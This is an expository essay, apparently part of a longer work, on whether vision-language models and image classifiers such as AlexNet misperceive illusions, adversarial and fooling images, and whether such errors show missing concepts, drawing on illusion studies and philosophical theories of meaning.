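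In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) tested eight models on ten well-known illusions. He paired each illusion with a simpler control picture and a lookalike without the trick, such as a plain drawing of a duck in place of the famous drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro handled the real illusions well, partly because Ullman gave credit both for reporting the illusory appearance and for explaining the trick. But they also treated most of the lookalikes as illusions, which he calls "illusion-illusions". When the prompt began "In the following visual illusion", they did this for all or nearly all of the lookalikes.

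That prompt contains a false statement, so some of the errors under it may come from accepting that statement. This can't explain the errors under the neutral prompt. Ullman accepts that people who know the checker shadow might glance at its lookalike and say that the squares match, but he expects them to notice the difference when they look more closely. The three models even reported illusions in some control pictures, which he had included only to check that the models could answer the basic question.

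In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) asked models two questions about each picture: which circle *is* bigger, and which circle *appears* bigger. Both questions allowed the answer "the same". The pictures covered 14 kinds of illusion, and 52 people answered the same questions. The table shows how often the models and the people got both questions right. The human column uses the most common answer for each picture, so it doesn't show individual mistakes.

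| Picture | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine illusion | 75.0% | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| Fake illusion, with a real difference | 14.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Same real difference, surroundings removed | 52.4% | 11.8% | 100% |

On the genuine illusions, GPT-4o seemed to separate appearance from fact better than people did. People usually lost marks on the factual question, because the illusion had fooled them. The result reversed on the fake illusions, where GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 usually said correctly that one circle appeared bigger but wrongly that the two were the same size. Shinozaki and colleagues scored the models only on fake versions of illusions they had already got right, so these results cover just 21 pictures for GPT-4o and 17 for Claude 3.5.

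Shinozaki and colleagues conclude that the models relied on what they had learned about illusions. This fits the results for GPT-4o, which did much better once the surrounding shapes that suggested an illusion were removed. It fits Claude 3.5's results less well, because that model still missed most of the real differences without those shapes. Claude 3.5 may have been poor at comparing simple shapes, or may have tended to answer "the same".

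### Telling a model the truth about an illusion

Many human illusions persist after people learn the truth. Researchers can test whether the same happens in a vision-language model, unlike in AlexNet, by stating the truth in the prompt. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 this way, the newest models in any of these illusion studies. He drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions and collected 460,800 answers. Each question had eight versions, including a neutral one about how the picture looks, one about the physical fact, and one that stated the truth and then asked how the picture looks "even so".

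That last wording hints that the answer should not be "the same", and a model might also just prefer the word "top". Watanabe therefore drew a reversed version of each picture. For the Müller-Lyer illusion, he swapped the fins so that the other line should look longer. Among answers that named one side, he calculated

D = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ is the number of answers naming the side that the illusion favours and n₂ is the number naming the other side. A model that always answers "top" is right about half of the pictures and gets 0.5. A model whose answers always follow the fins gets 1. For illusions with yes-or-no questions, he compared the answers with those for control pictures that lacked the illusion.

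In the table, "thinking" is a setting that lets the model reason before it answers. The last column shows how many illusions clearly affected the answers after the prompt had stated the truth.

| Model | Illusion reported as fact | Illusion reported as appearance, after the truth | D, after the truth | Illusions with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
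| Haiku 5.5, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

Sonnet almost never gave the illusory answer when asked for the fact, but it usually gave that answer when asked about appearance, even after reading that it was false. Its D was 1.00 for the Müller-Lyer lines and the checker shadow, so its answers changed to match when Watanabe reversed the picture. Sonnet also did not always accept what the prompt stated. When the prompt falsely said that the line that the illusion makes look shorter was slightly longer, Sonnet still mostly gave the illusory answer, though it usually accepted the false statement on control pictures with no illusion.

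These results look much better than those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but Watanabe did not repeat the test that those models failed. Sonnet chose the correct side at least 99% of the time in pictures with a real difference of 10%, but those were controls, without the fins or surrounding circles that cause the illusion. A model that answers "the same" whenever someone asks for the facts about a famous figure would do just as well on his genuine illusions. Nobody can say whether the newest models have overcome the fault that Ullman found until someone tests them on illusion figures that contain a real difference.

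Some evidence suggests that they have not. For a few figures, both models reported the illusion almost as often when Watanabe had removed it as when it was present. The Kanizsa triangle is an illusory triangle that people see between three notched discs. When he turned the notches outwards, which removes the triangle, the models still reported one 90% to 100% of the time. The Ouchi pattern is a design that seems to shimmer, and at least 94% of the time the models said that its control version was moving or shimmering. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the reasoning that preceded the models' answers included the illusion's name and its typical answer.

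### Counting the legs on an altered animal

Models can also answer from remembered facts instead of the picture when no illusion is involved. For *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), researchers generated pictures of 91 well-known animals with one extra leg, such as a five-legged dog or a three-legged bird, and asked models to count the legs. A model that relies on what it knows about dogs will report four legs instead of the five in the picture. The researchers made each picture in three sizes to check whether resolution affected the result.

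*CounterCount* (2026) extends the idea to other parts that usually come in a set number, such as ears and wheels, and marks where those parts are in the picture. It cites several studies in which models gave the usual answer even though the picture supported a different one.

Relying on expectations is sensible when a picture is badly blurred, and "four" would then be a reasonable answer. But a sharp picture with five separate legs is strong evidence, and a person who has to count them can check each leg in turn. A model that answers "four" to that picture has given its expectation too much weight or not used the picture at all.

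The model could also just be bad at counting. To rule this out, researchers have to check that its wrong answers are mostly the usual number for that object, and that it can count things that have no usual number. They can also compare its answers with and without the picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes this comparison and then tests whether a model's internal activity reveals which answers did not depend on the picture.

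### Using the picture or repeating what people write

Sonnet 5.5 can give different answers when asked how a picture looks and how it actually is. AlexNet could not do this for any picture. Vision-language models may distinguish between appearance and fact, as classifiers could not. Or they may be repeating what people usually write, which for a famous illusion is that the lines look different but are the same. Watanabe says that his data do not show which explanation is correct.

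His reversed pictures rule out the crudest kind of repetition, because a model can follow the fins when they change places only by extracting from the picture which line has which fins. But it could then apply a rule it has read, that the line with outward fins looks longer. A person who had never seen the figure could answer in the same way from a textbook and an accurate description of the drawing. The answers also stayed the same when the model was told that the lines are equal, but this doesn't rule out the use of such a rule, because the textbook describes how the lines look in the same way whether or not the reader knows they are equal.

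Simple repetition doesn't explain Sonnet's answers to the Ponzo illusion, though. In this illusion, two equal lines lie between converging lines like railway tracks, and the one nearer the narrow end looks longer. It is as well known as most of the others, but Sonnet's answers did not follow the converging lines (D was about 0.5). If Sonnet was using a remembered rule, it either failed to apply the rule to these drawings or did not pick out the right details from them.

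The factual answers are the best evidence that the models do not have these illusions in the way people do. Asking people for the facts does not rid them of an illusion. In Shinozaki and colleagues' experiment, the most common human answer to the factual question was wrong for 37.5% of the genuine illusions. Sonnet gave the illusory answer to such questions less than 1% of the time. Either it compared the lines without being misled by the fins, or it remembered that such lines are equal. In both cases, its answer about appearance probably describes how the figure looks to people.

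A stricter test would use an illusion that nobody has written about. Researchers could design one, measure its effect on people, and show it to a model before publishing anything. They could also change the strength of a known illusion in small steps. Suppose people judge two Müller-Lyer lines to be equal when one is 5% longer, and a change in the angle of the fins raises this to 10%. A model that has the illusion should switch its answer at about the same points, while a model that has only learned which line is supposed to look longer need not. Watanabe's drawing program can vary the length and angle of the fins, but he collected no human judgments to compare with the models' answers.

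## Whether a wrong label is a misperception

A user can ask a vision-language model whether its answer describes how a picture looks or what is really in it. AlexNet gave an image of static only the label "robin", so people have to work out for themselves what the label means before they can call it a mistake. A label can be false only if it makes a claim.

### Two readings of a label

The label "robin" could mean that there is a robin in the picture (the presence reading) or that "robin" fits the picture better than any of the other 999 labels (the best-fit reading). When the picture is just static, the label is false on the presence reading. It may still be true on the best-fit reading, because some label has to fit the static best, and it could be "robin".

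The best-fit reading needs a standard of fit, and human judgment is a more sensible one than the network's own score. If the highest-scoring label always counted as the best fit, AlexNet could never be wrong, even when it labels an ordinary photograph of a dog "teapot". Judged by people, the label for a fooling image is sometimes true and often false, since people did better than chance at matching labels to Nguyen's images of static but usually preferred a different label for his patterned images. The label "gibbon" for the altered panda photograph is false on both readings, because "panda" was on the list and fits the photograph far better.

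Softmax output can also be read as a variant of the best-fit reading, in which the label means that if the picture shows exactly one of the listed things, there is a 99% chance that it is a robin. This suits the training, in which every picture belonged to one of the categories. But the static shows none of them, and it is hard to say what would then make the statement false. Similarly, someone who points at a button and says "if that's a coin, it's a Roman one" has not obviously said anything untrue.

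We can't tell from the network's arithmetic whether a wrong label is a misperception. AlexNet turned the pixel values of the static into 1,000 percentages without any error in the calculation. The philosopher Egan holds that explanations in cognitive science need to mention only what a system computes and the surroundings it works in. On this view, saying that the system represents edges or robins is a convenient gloss. Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, objects that adversarial errors don't fit this view. They surprised researchers who already knew what classifiers compute, and networks with quite different constants make the same errors. The proposed explanations refer to things in the world, such as features of objects.

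Facchin's objection is only partly convincing. The surprise may just mean that the calculation was too long for anyone to foresee the result. And in the small networks that Stevinson and colleagues built, attacks nearly always transferred when the networks arranged their features in the same way and rarely did otherwise, so the arithmetic can account for some shared errors. But it can't explain why "robin" is wrong for static and right for a photograph of a robin, because a label can be right or wrong only if it is about something.

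A classifier's label might be about something only for the people who read it. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about applying philosophical theories of meaning to neural networks, discusses a classifier that labels a raccoon a cat. One speaker suggests that this is a mistake only because people have decided that the classifier should pick out real cats. He compares it to a false sentence in Wikipedia, which misleads readers although the website believes nothing. If he is right, the wrong label is not a misperception, because a misperception would have to be the network's own mistake.

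### "Robin or certain static"

A simple theory of meaning holds that a state means whatever causes it. Photographs of robins cause the state in which AlexNet's "robin" output far exceeds the others, but so does the static, every time, because the same pixels always produce the same scores. The theory therefore gives no reason to say that the state means "robin" and is wrong about the static, rather than that it means "robin or such static" and is right about both. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement with "or" in it. Any further mistake can be explained away by adding its cause to the list of things the state means.

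The problem is just as serious for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Joan, who believes that there is a cat nearby. Cats usually cause this belief, but once a small fox does. On the simple theory, her belief means "there is a cat or a small fox", so she has made no mistake. She plainly has, so the simple theory must be wrong.

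Critics who say that AlexNet mistook static for a robin need a better explanation of why R means "robin", and so do those who reply that the network misperceives just as people do. The word itself doesn't explain this, because engineers attached it to one of the network's 1,000 outputs and could rename that output without changing any of the network's calculations.

### Meaning from training

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed several solutions in the 1980s, most of which look to the past. In the earliest, a state means whatever it perfectly matched while the system was learning. In symbols, R means F if

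P(F | R) = 1

during learning, where P(F | R) is the probability that F is present when R occurs. Anything else that causes R later causes an error. AlexNet did not train on the static, so R would be wrong about it.

But learning is almost never perfect, as Buckner (2022) points out in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*. A network that gets 42.6% of test photographs wrong presumably confused some other birds with robins during training. If so, R perfectly matched only a mixed collection of robins and whatever else activated it, and its content is again a disjunction.

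Dretske later relaxed the requirement, but too many things meet the looser version. Suppose that 90% of the training photographs that produced R showed a robin, 97% showed a small bird, and 99% had a patch of orange next to brown. R is then a fairly good sign of all three and the best sign of the patch. If R means the patch, the network makes no mistake when it produces R for static that contains one. Buckner presents this as a dilemma, because the strict version settles what a state means but has no realistic place for error, while the loose version allows for error but doesn't settle the meaning.

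Dretske also appealed to functions. A heart is for pumping blood even if disease stops it from doing so, and a state can likewise have the function of indicating robins and fail to do so. On the usual account, a thing gets its function from its history. Hearts are for pumping blood because doing so helped our ancestors survive. Training gives a classifier such a history. It kept changes to AlexNet's constants that made R occur with photographs labelled "robin", so indicating robins is plausibly R's function, and the static makes R fail at it. R would keep this function after training ends, since its history doesn't change.

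This is the best argument that AlexNet made an error, but it assumes the presence reading. Every training picture showed something on the list, so the pictures that contained a robin were nearly the same as the pictures that "robin" fitted best. Any change that made R a better indicator that a robin was present also made it a better indicator that "robin" was the best fit. Training therefore could not have favoured the presence reading over the best-fit reading.

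Dretske himself found a similar problem in certain ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. In that case the magnets have failed if their function is to find places without oxygen, but have worked properly if it is to find magnetic north. Natural selection does not settle which function they have, because the bacteria found oxygen-free sediment *by* following magnetic north.

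Dretske's solution in 1986 was that a creature represents a distant thing, and not just the nearby signs of it, only if it can keep learning new ways to detect that thing. A birdwatcher can learn to recognise robins by their song, then by their nests, so no fixed list of signs covers what she means by "robin". A classifier that has stopped learning is limited to the signs it has already learned, so it would not meet this requirement. But the requirement also seems to rule out error in any perceptual system an animal is born with, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske appears to have dropped it as a general rule by 1988.

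### Meaning from use

Ruth Millikan, another philosopher who explains meaning through functions, gives a larger role to whatever uses a state. Roughly, a state means the condition that must hold for its user to succeed as earlier users did. A frog's visual system sends a signal when something small, dark and moving comes near, and the frog's tongue shoots out. This helped the frog's ancestors when the thing was food, so the signal means that food is there. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error, even though the pellet is small, dark and moving.

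AlexNet has no inner counterpart to the tongue, because the label is its final output, so any user of the label has to be outside the network. Millikan's account allows this, since her examples include the beaver that slaps its tail on the water to warn other beavers. But with outside users, the same network's labels could mean different things in different products. Suppose a wildlife app files photographs under AlexNet's labels, and people keep using it because they find robins under "robin". There the label means that a robin is present, and it is false of the static. A party game that tells players which object their scribble most resembles could use the same network. In the game, "robin" would mean only that a robin is the best fit, which might be true of the static.

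Unlike training alone, Millikan's theory can therefore settle which reading is right, but only for a network with an established use. Nobody in Nguyen's laboratory relied on the label to find a bird, so the theory does not settle that case. When people do use the label, the error belongs to the network and its users together, which does not show that the network misperceived anything.

### Meaning from correction

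Buckner looks to the future instead, developing an idea he finds in Dretske's 1986 work. On his theory, a state is about whatever it would come to track better if the system revised it through its own error correction. He has in mind systems that predict what they will sense next. An animal that takes a plastic decoy for a duck will expect feathers and quacking. When the quacking doesn't come, the animal can register the error and give more weight to quacking next time. Its state was about ducks all along because such revisions would make it track ducks better.

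An attractive consequence of this view is that learners can misapply a word before they are able to apply it correctly. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past abilities don't show that her word meant only cats. But she was going to learn the difference, as nearly all children do, and on this view that means her word was already about cats and her remark was a mistake. Buckner sums up the principle as "fool me indefinitely, shame on my contents", and denies this kind of meaning to a frog that would snap at pellets forever.

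The case for saying that AlexNet misperceives is weaker than the frog comparison might suggest. AlexNet no longer learns, so it cannot correct R. Even while it was learning, its corrections came from labels that people had supplied. Buckner excludes this kind of learning from his theory because someone outside the system has already decided what counts as a robin. Nguyen's retraining has the same problem, since the researchers chose the fooling images and labeled them as such. Buckner writes in a note that if a system cannot improve, its representations should get no more ambitious a meaning than its best discriminations support. For R, that might be something like "robin-like pattern", which could be true of the static.

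Suppose engineers copy a self-correcting network and switch off learning in the copy. Both networks respond to the same static in the same way, yet the theory seems to imply that only the original can be mistaken about robins. This is awkward because a person whose brain injury prevents new learning can surely still mistake a coat for an intruder. One could relax the theory to cover these cases by requiring only that the system can detect its errors, as Bielecka and Miłkowski do in work that Buckner cites. The injured person meets this requirement because they can turn on the light and see a coat.

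AlexNet would fail this weaker test too. It has no expectations about what a second look would show, so it has no way to detect its mistake. A commenter on the online dialogue proposed much the same test, using the example of someone who takes a cow for a horse at night. On this view, the mistake is confidently expecting a torch to reveal a horse.

If Buckner is right, the argument from error can no longer rely on the premise that AlexNet confidently called static a robin. But this is a poor defence of the network. The only reason R isn't wrong about the static is that it was never about robins in the full sense, and that is equally true for the photographs AlexNet labelled correctly.

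### Looking like a robin and looking to be one

Zhou and Firestone defend something close to the best-fit reading. Their argument rests on the difference between looking like a thing, as a cloud can look like a dog, and looking to be that thing. A snakeskin shoe shares features with a snake, and a rubber duck with a duck, but neither looks to be the real thing. Classifiers have no way to express this difference. Of the idea that fooling images look like bagels and pinwheels without looking to *be* them, Zhou and Firestone write, "Perhaps CNNs would agree, if they could." (A CNN is a convolutional network, such as AlexNet.)

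AlexNet certainly could not have given a more careful answer, but not all networks have this limitation. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) notes that most of the leading object detectors, which locate objects within a picture, have an extra "background" class. The suggestion that a network would agree if it could is a prediction about what it will do when given the chance.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran a simple version of this test on handwritten digits. They gave several networks 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever a digit got more than 50% confidence. A network with an ordinary softmax step made errors on 98.35% of the images. They then replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, which turns each raw score f into

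1 / (1 + exp(−f)).

These separate outputs do not have to add up to 100%. For scores of −98, −99 and −100, softmax gives the top label 66.5%, while separate outputs give all three labels practically zero. The network could now reject every digit, but it still made errors on 68% of the noise images, with an average confidence of 87.9% on those errors.

Having to choose from a list therefore explains some of the errors, but probably not most of them. However, the noise was rather extreme. Its values followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the digits were on the paper's usual scale of 0 to 1, about two-thirds of the noise values fell outside the range of possible pixel values.

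A defender could also say that the choice was still forced during training. Every training picture contained a digit, so the output for "3" had only ever needed to distinguish a 3 from other digits, never from an image with no digit. Retraining tests this stronger version of the defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on noise as well, it stopped making errors on noise of that kind and read real digits as well as before, but one calculated step away from the noise fooled it again. Nguyen's digit networks behaved similarly when they had a label for fooling images. His ImageNet network did much better, but it also put most of the recognisable Picbreeder pictures under that label. The networks learned to reject the sort of image they had been trained to reject, and there is little sign that they could already make this distinction and lacked only a way to express it.

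Some evidence points the other way. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), Bendale and Boult added a layer called OpenMax to existing ImageNet networks, which they left unchanged. The layer uses patterns of activity just before the final scores to estimate the chance that a picture belongs to none of the known categories. It did better than rejecting pictures with low softmax confidence when tested on thousands of fooling images and pictures of unfamiliar things. So the forced choice had discarded some useful information, as it had in the network that Hechtlinger and colleagues adapted. A harder test would be to evolve new images against the network and the added layer together, as Nguyen did after each round of retraining.

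These experiments don't quite test what Zhou and Firestone proposed. "None of these" is the right answer for static, but it is a poor answer for a rubber duck because it leaves out the resemblance to a duck. A direct test would give a network two outputs for each label, one for resemblance and one for presence, and train it on toys, drawings and statues as well as real animals. Researchers could then show it fooling images. If it gave the robin static a high score for resemblance and a low one for presence, that would be good evidence for their proposal. If both scores were high, the lack of a suitable answer could not explain the error.

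### Perception and judgement

People can distinguish a likeness from the real thing, and they can also disagree with what they see. In the checker shadow illusion, square B still looks lighter than square A to people who have measured the greys and know they match. If belief and appearance were a single state, the measurement should have changed both, but it changed only what people believe. This is why philosophers and psychologists commonly separate perception from judgement. Even if the lighter look is described as a lasting temptation to judge that B is lighter, which the person resists, the measurement changed the person's judgement and left the temptation in place.

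Perception and judgement can go wrong separately. In the checker shadow illusion, a person who correctly judges that two squares are the same shade still sees them as different. A birdwatcher with a misprinted guide may see a bird clearly but wrongly judge it to be a robin. Many of the students in Rieth's study seem to have made both errors, since they reported faces in pure noise and later believed that some of the faces had really been there.

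AlexNet is hard to divide into perception and judgement. Even if we call the activity of its earlier layers perception and the label judgement, the label depends only on that activity. A person's judgement can contradict what the person sees because it can also draw on a ruler, a memory or a friend's word. Nothing in AlexNet could contradict the earlier layers. Zhou and Firestone likewise suspect that such networks do not separate recognising from reasoning.

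OpenMax brings a network slightly closer to having two levels, because the original scores can still be highest for "robin" while the added layer rejects the picture. But the added layer has no separate source of information and can only reject a picture when the network's pattern of activity is unusual. A vision-language model does have a separate source, because a user can tell it the truth in words. It remains unclear, though, whether Sonnet's separate answers about appearance and fact reflect two such levels or familiar sentences about illusions.

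When the parity reply relies on the checker shadow and similar illusions, as it usually does, it compares unlike things. People who fall for the checker shadow show that they understand shadows and surfaces by what they say about it afterwards, but AlexNet has no later stage at which it could do the same. The critic has a similar problem if a classifier corresponds only to the perceptual part of a person, because its errors are then evidence about that part, and nobody infers from a person's persistent illusion that the person lacks understanding.

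People normally experience the way something looks, but the comparison does not show whether a network has visual experience. Shared errors are not evidence that it does, because a program that merely reproduced people's answers would make the same errors. An animal with very unusual eyes might make mistakes that no person would make and still experience what it sees, so different errors are not evidence that a network lacks experience. Dretske, Millikan and Buckner explain how a state could be wrong in terms of its history, its use or its correction, and their explanations would apply whether or not the system experienced anything. Anyone who thinks that misperceiving requires experience would need other evidence before saying that AlexNet had misperceived the static.

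## Whether the errors show that a concept is missing

Even if AlexNet didn't misperceive the static, labeling it a robin could still be a sign that it lacks the concept of a robin. That would be enough for the argument from error, because its conclusion is about understanding and doesn't depend on what the label meant. However, philosophers and psychologists disagree about what it takes to have a concept, so the same error can be strong evidence of a missing concept on one account and almost no evidence on another.

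### Sorting, recombining and thinking about robins

On the least demanding account, anyone who can reliably tell robins from other things has the concept of a robin. Boge (2024) points out in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that psychologists often use the word "concept" in roughly this way. This allows them to credit animals with concepts if the animals respond suitably to different things.

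If having the concept means being able to sort pictures correctly, a confident error on noise counts against AlexNet, but only as one error among many. Nobody sorts perfectly, so a system should be judged by how often it is right and over what range of pictures. AlexNet's record on photographs of robins and similar birds would be better evidence of this than a piece of static that a program took thousands of rounds to find. The static does show that AlexNet's ability doesn't extend far beyond ordinary photographs. That is a gap, since people reject static easily, but it doesn't take away AlexNet's ability to sort ordinary photographs.

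The philosopher Elisabeth Camp requires more, including that an animal can combine its representations in different ways. In an example Boge takes from her, a dog treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog only as a threat. The first dog plausibly has separate representations of each of the other dogs, of partners and of threats, and can recombine them. Camp also requires that an animal can use its representations when the things they represent are absent, as many animals do when they travel to a distant place by a new route.

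Newen and Bartels reached a similar view by considering the parrot Alex, whom the psychologist Irene Pepperberg tested on colours and shapes. Alex could say whether two objects were the same or different, and in which respect, even for objects he had never seen. Newen and Bartels hold that a creature has the concept of red only if it also has a concept of another colour and of at least two contrasting properties of a different kind, such as round and square. Its representations must also combine in the same ways as the properties, since a thing can be red and square but not red and green. They call this structure a minimal semantic net.

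AlexNet's labels don't meet these requirements. The network can't combine "robin" with "asleep", "wooden" or "not", and it produces the label only in response to a picture. Both would be true even if it had given the static very low confidence. So if Camp or Newen and Bartels are right, AlexNet lacks the concept of a robin, as the argument from error concludes, but the error doesn't help establish this. The error is also compatible with having the concept. A birdwatcher with a disorder that makes her see birds in static could still think about sleeping robins, wooden robins and gardens without robins.

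The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that having the concept of a robin means being able to think about robins as such, and he denied that it is an ability to sort things. "As such" matters because two concepts can apply to exactly the same things. Triangles, for example, are exactly the closed figures with three straight sides, so no sorting test could distinguish people who think of them as three-angled from people who think of them as three-sided. Perfect sorting would therefore not prove that AlexNet had the concept of a robin. Nor would bad sorting prove that it lacked the concept, since many people can think about elms but could not pick one out in a park.

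On the accounts of Camp, Newen and Bartels, and Fodor, therefore, someone who understands robins could still confidently call static a robin. If concepts are sorting abilities, this error rules out the concept only if having the concept requires sorting static correctly. It is still plausible that a system without the concept is much more likely to make the error than a system with it. The error would then be evidence that the concept is missing, and the strength of that evidence would depend on how the researchers obtained the error.

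### Stand-ins for concepts

Boge proposes that networks develop "functional concept proxies", a position between crediting them with concepts and dismissing them as statistics. Something inside a network is a functional concept proxy relative to a set of tasks if it has the same effects as a concept would in all of those tasks, but not in at least one task outside the set. Similarly, a person acting as your proxy might vote for you at a company meeting but does not take your place at home.

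He has good evidence that networks contain things that function as concepts. Bau and colleagues found units in an image generator that were active where it drew trees. The more of these units they switched off, the fewer trees the generator drew. Chang and colleagues trained a network to pick out simulated particle collisions that involved a new particle, then reweighted the data so that the particle's mass no longer distinguished these collisions from others. In the simplest version, the network's performance fell to chance, so it had depended on information about mass. A third network, called SciNet, learned to predict the movement of a pendulum. Of the three units in its narrowest layer, one matched the damping constant in the physicists' equation, another matched the spring constant, and the third was barely active.

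Boge denies that these networks have the concepts of a tree, a mass or a spring. The particle network had no conception of particles colliding or decaying, so it would fail at any task that required connecting mass with collisions or decays. He also thinks that networks make connections no person would make. Some units in the same image generator added greyish-violet smudges to its bedrooms, and Bau and colleagues improved the pictures by switching these units off. A person who learned what bedrooms contain would never learn that beds go with violet smudges. Boge argues that if the smudges are as meaningful to the network as the beds, it is doubtful that anything is meaningful to it.

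The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that the generator represented the smudges as part of a bedroom. They might have been a by-product of how it assembled its pictures, much as a photocopier adds streaks to a letter. The researchers got better pictures of bedrooms by removing the units, which fits this explanation at least as well.

Boge argues more directly from adversarial images. He compares a network that fails after a tiny change to an image with a police officer who lets a wanted man through a checkpoint because the man is wearing a little make-up. We would more naturally suspect that something is wrong with the officer, and it would be strange to say that he has alien concepts. Boge also imagines that the parrot Alex, whose only examples of round shapes were perfect circles, correctly called a yellow ellipse round but failed after someone stretched it slightly and darkened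 its colour. We would conclude that Alex had learned only to group certain stimuli together.

The comparison with make-up assumes that the change is small for the officer as well as for us. The change to the panda was small to human eyes, but a network receives it in full. Boge's better examples involve changes that people can see. Networks trained to resist one kind of attack often still fail against others, including simulated snow and fog. Heavier snow hides more of the object but is not generally more likely to mislead them, so a shortage of visible evidence can't explain the errors. The networks seem instead to have relied on patterns of pixels that happened to accompany the object.

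Boge accepts that his definition is very permissive. An automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a functional concept proxy for "person", although only because its engineers built one in. He thinks deep networks are special because they develop proxies by themselves, sometimes for things that people have no concept of. He calls this the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", after the horse that only seemed to do arithmetic. A network could predict something correctly from a real pattern that no scientist has noticed, and be unable to explain it to anyone. So even if Boge is right that AlexNet has no concept of a robin, its success on photographs wasn't necessarily a trick.

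### Concepts that nobody put on the list

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, is more willing to speak of concepts in networks. He treats having a concept as a matter of abilities and requires neither consciousness nor mental states. He separates a concept's extension, the things it applies to, from its meaning. A network has the extension of "cat" if its activity distinguishes cats from other things. To have the meaning, it must also represent some relations between "cat" and other concepts, such as that cats are animals and usually have four legs and fur.

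Labels teach a network only a word's extension, the things it applies to, but Räz thinks that networks also pick up some of the word's meaning. His main example is a scene-labelling network that Bau and colleagues studied. One of its units responded to aeroplanes, although "aeroplane" was not one of its labels. A feature like this helps with both "airfield" and "hangar", so the network had apparently learned something about what the two have in common. If AlexNet similarly reused a feature for beaks or wings across its bird labels, by Räz's standard it had learned a little of what "robin" means. This would still be true if it gave static a high "robin" score, though such a score would show that a picture with no bird in it can produce the label.

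It is hard to tell which concept a unit represents. Räz notes that where we see a plane, the network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Photographs of airfields can't easily distinguish the two, because nearly every shiny barred tube in them is a plane. Mistakes are more useful. If the unit also responds strongly to a striped drainpipe, it probably doesn't represent planes. Fooling images may therefore be better evidence about which concept a network has acquired than about whether it has acquired any.

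The network may still lack the concept. Researchers have found single units that respond to seemingly unrelated things, such as cats and cars. This may be a case of superposition, or the unit may not represent either one. Räz says that adversarial images may be cases where a network fails to represent anything, but that they may also contain useful patterns or artefacts.

### Patterns that come from the instrument

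Critics said that the patterns behind adversarial errors were clumps of random noise, while defenders said that they were real patterns in the photographs. Buckner thought the debate had overlooked a third possibility, so he introduced the idea of artefacts, which are systematic patterns produced by the interaction of an instrument with the world, such as lens flares.

One of his examples is the Doppler effect. Suppose a train moves at 30 metres a second and sounds a horn at 400 hertz. Sound travels at about 343 metres a second, so a listener on the platform hears

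400 × 343 / (343 − 30) ≈ 438 hertz

as the train approaches, and 400 × 343 / (343 + 30), or about 368 hertz, as it moves away. A naive listener concludes that the horn has changed its note. Someone who understands the cause can use the same change to work out the train's speed. The change in pitch is not noise, because it is the same every time, but it is also not a change in the horn.

Another example comes from mathematics. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. To approximate a signal that jumps from −1 to 1, they can use

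(4/π) × (sin x + sin 3x/3 + sin 5x/5 + …).

The sum always overshoots near the jump, and adding waves only moves the overshoot closer to it. With five waves, the sum peaks at about 1.18, 18 degrees past the jump. With 125 waves, the peak is about as high but only 0.7 degrees past the jump. The overshoot is therefore very useful for locating the jump, even though it gives the wrong value for the signal there. Buckner suggests that some of the features that make networks easy to fool are similar. They could help to predict the label of an ordinary photograph and still be misleading about what is in an unusual one.

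If an artefact caused AlexNet's response to the static, the error would be weaker evidence about its grasp of robins. The listener on the platform doesn't lack the concept of a note, and Buckner counts perceptual illusions as artefacts too. But people can learn where an artefact comes from and correct for it, while AlexNet could not. Engineers have to do this for a network. For example, computer-generated pictures once had telltale checkerboard patterns, which engineers corrected after tracing them to the way the networks enlarged an image.

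To tell artefacts from real patterns, Buckner recommends analysing the same data with many different kinds of network. A pattern that appears in the same way in all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one network. The patterned fooling images only partly pass this test. Two copies of AlexNet mostly gave them the same label, but the two were seldom both extremely confident, so much of that confidence came from the particular network. This comparison is not conclusive, because two networks of the same design could share an artefact.

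### Green, grue and robins

It is harder to say why the patterns that people use are the right ones. Buckner connects this problem with philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue". A thing is grue if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but "green" implies that emeralds will be green after that date, and "grue" implies that they will be blue. Everyone expects them to be green, but it is difficult to justify that expectation without assuming that "green" is the more natural word. If we had grown up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue before the date or green after it), we could define "green" as "grue before the date or bleen after it".

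The same puzzle applies to a classifier. Its training photographs fit our category "robin", but they fit equally well countless odd categories that agree with it on every photograph and also include some kinds of static. Goodman thought that we prefer "green" because we are used to it. The philosopher W. V. Quine replied that evolution shaped us to notice the similarities that helped our ancestors survive, which gives us some reason to trust them. He also expected scientists in mature fields to abandon these inherited similarities wherever others worked better.

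Buckner suggests that a network could respond to real patterns that people can't perceive. Many animals have four kinds of colour receptor where most people have three, and they can easily see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that are invisible to us. If a network did respond to such patterns, the difference between its categories and ours would be no more of a defect than the animals' colour vision.

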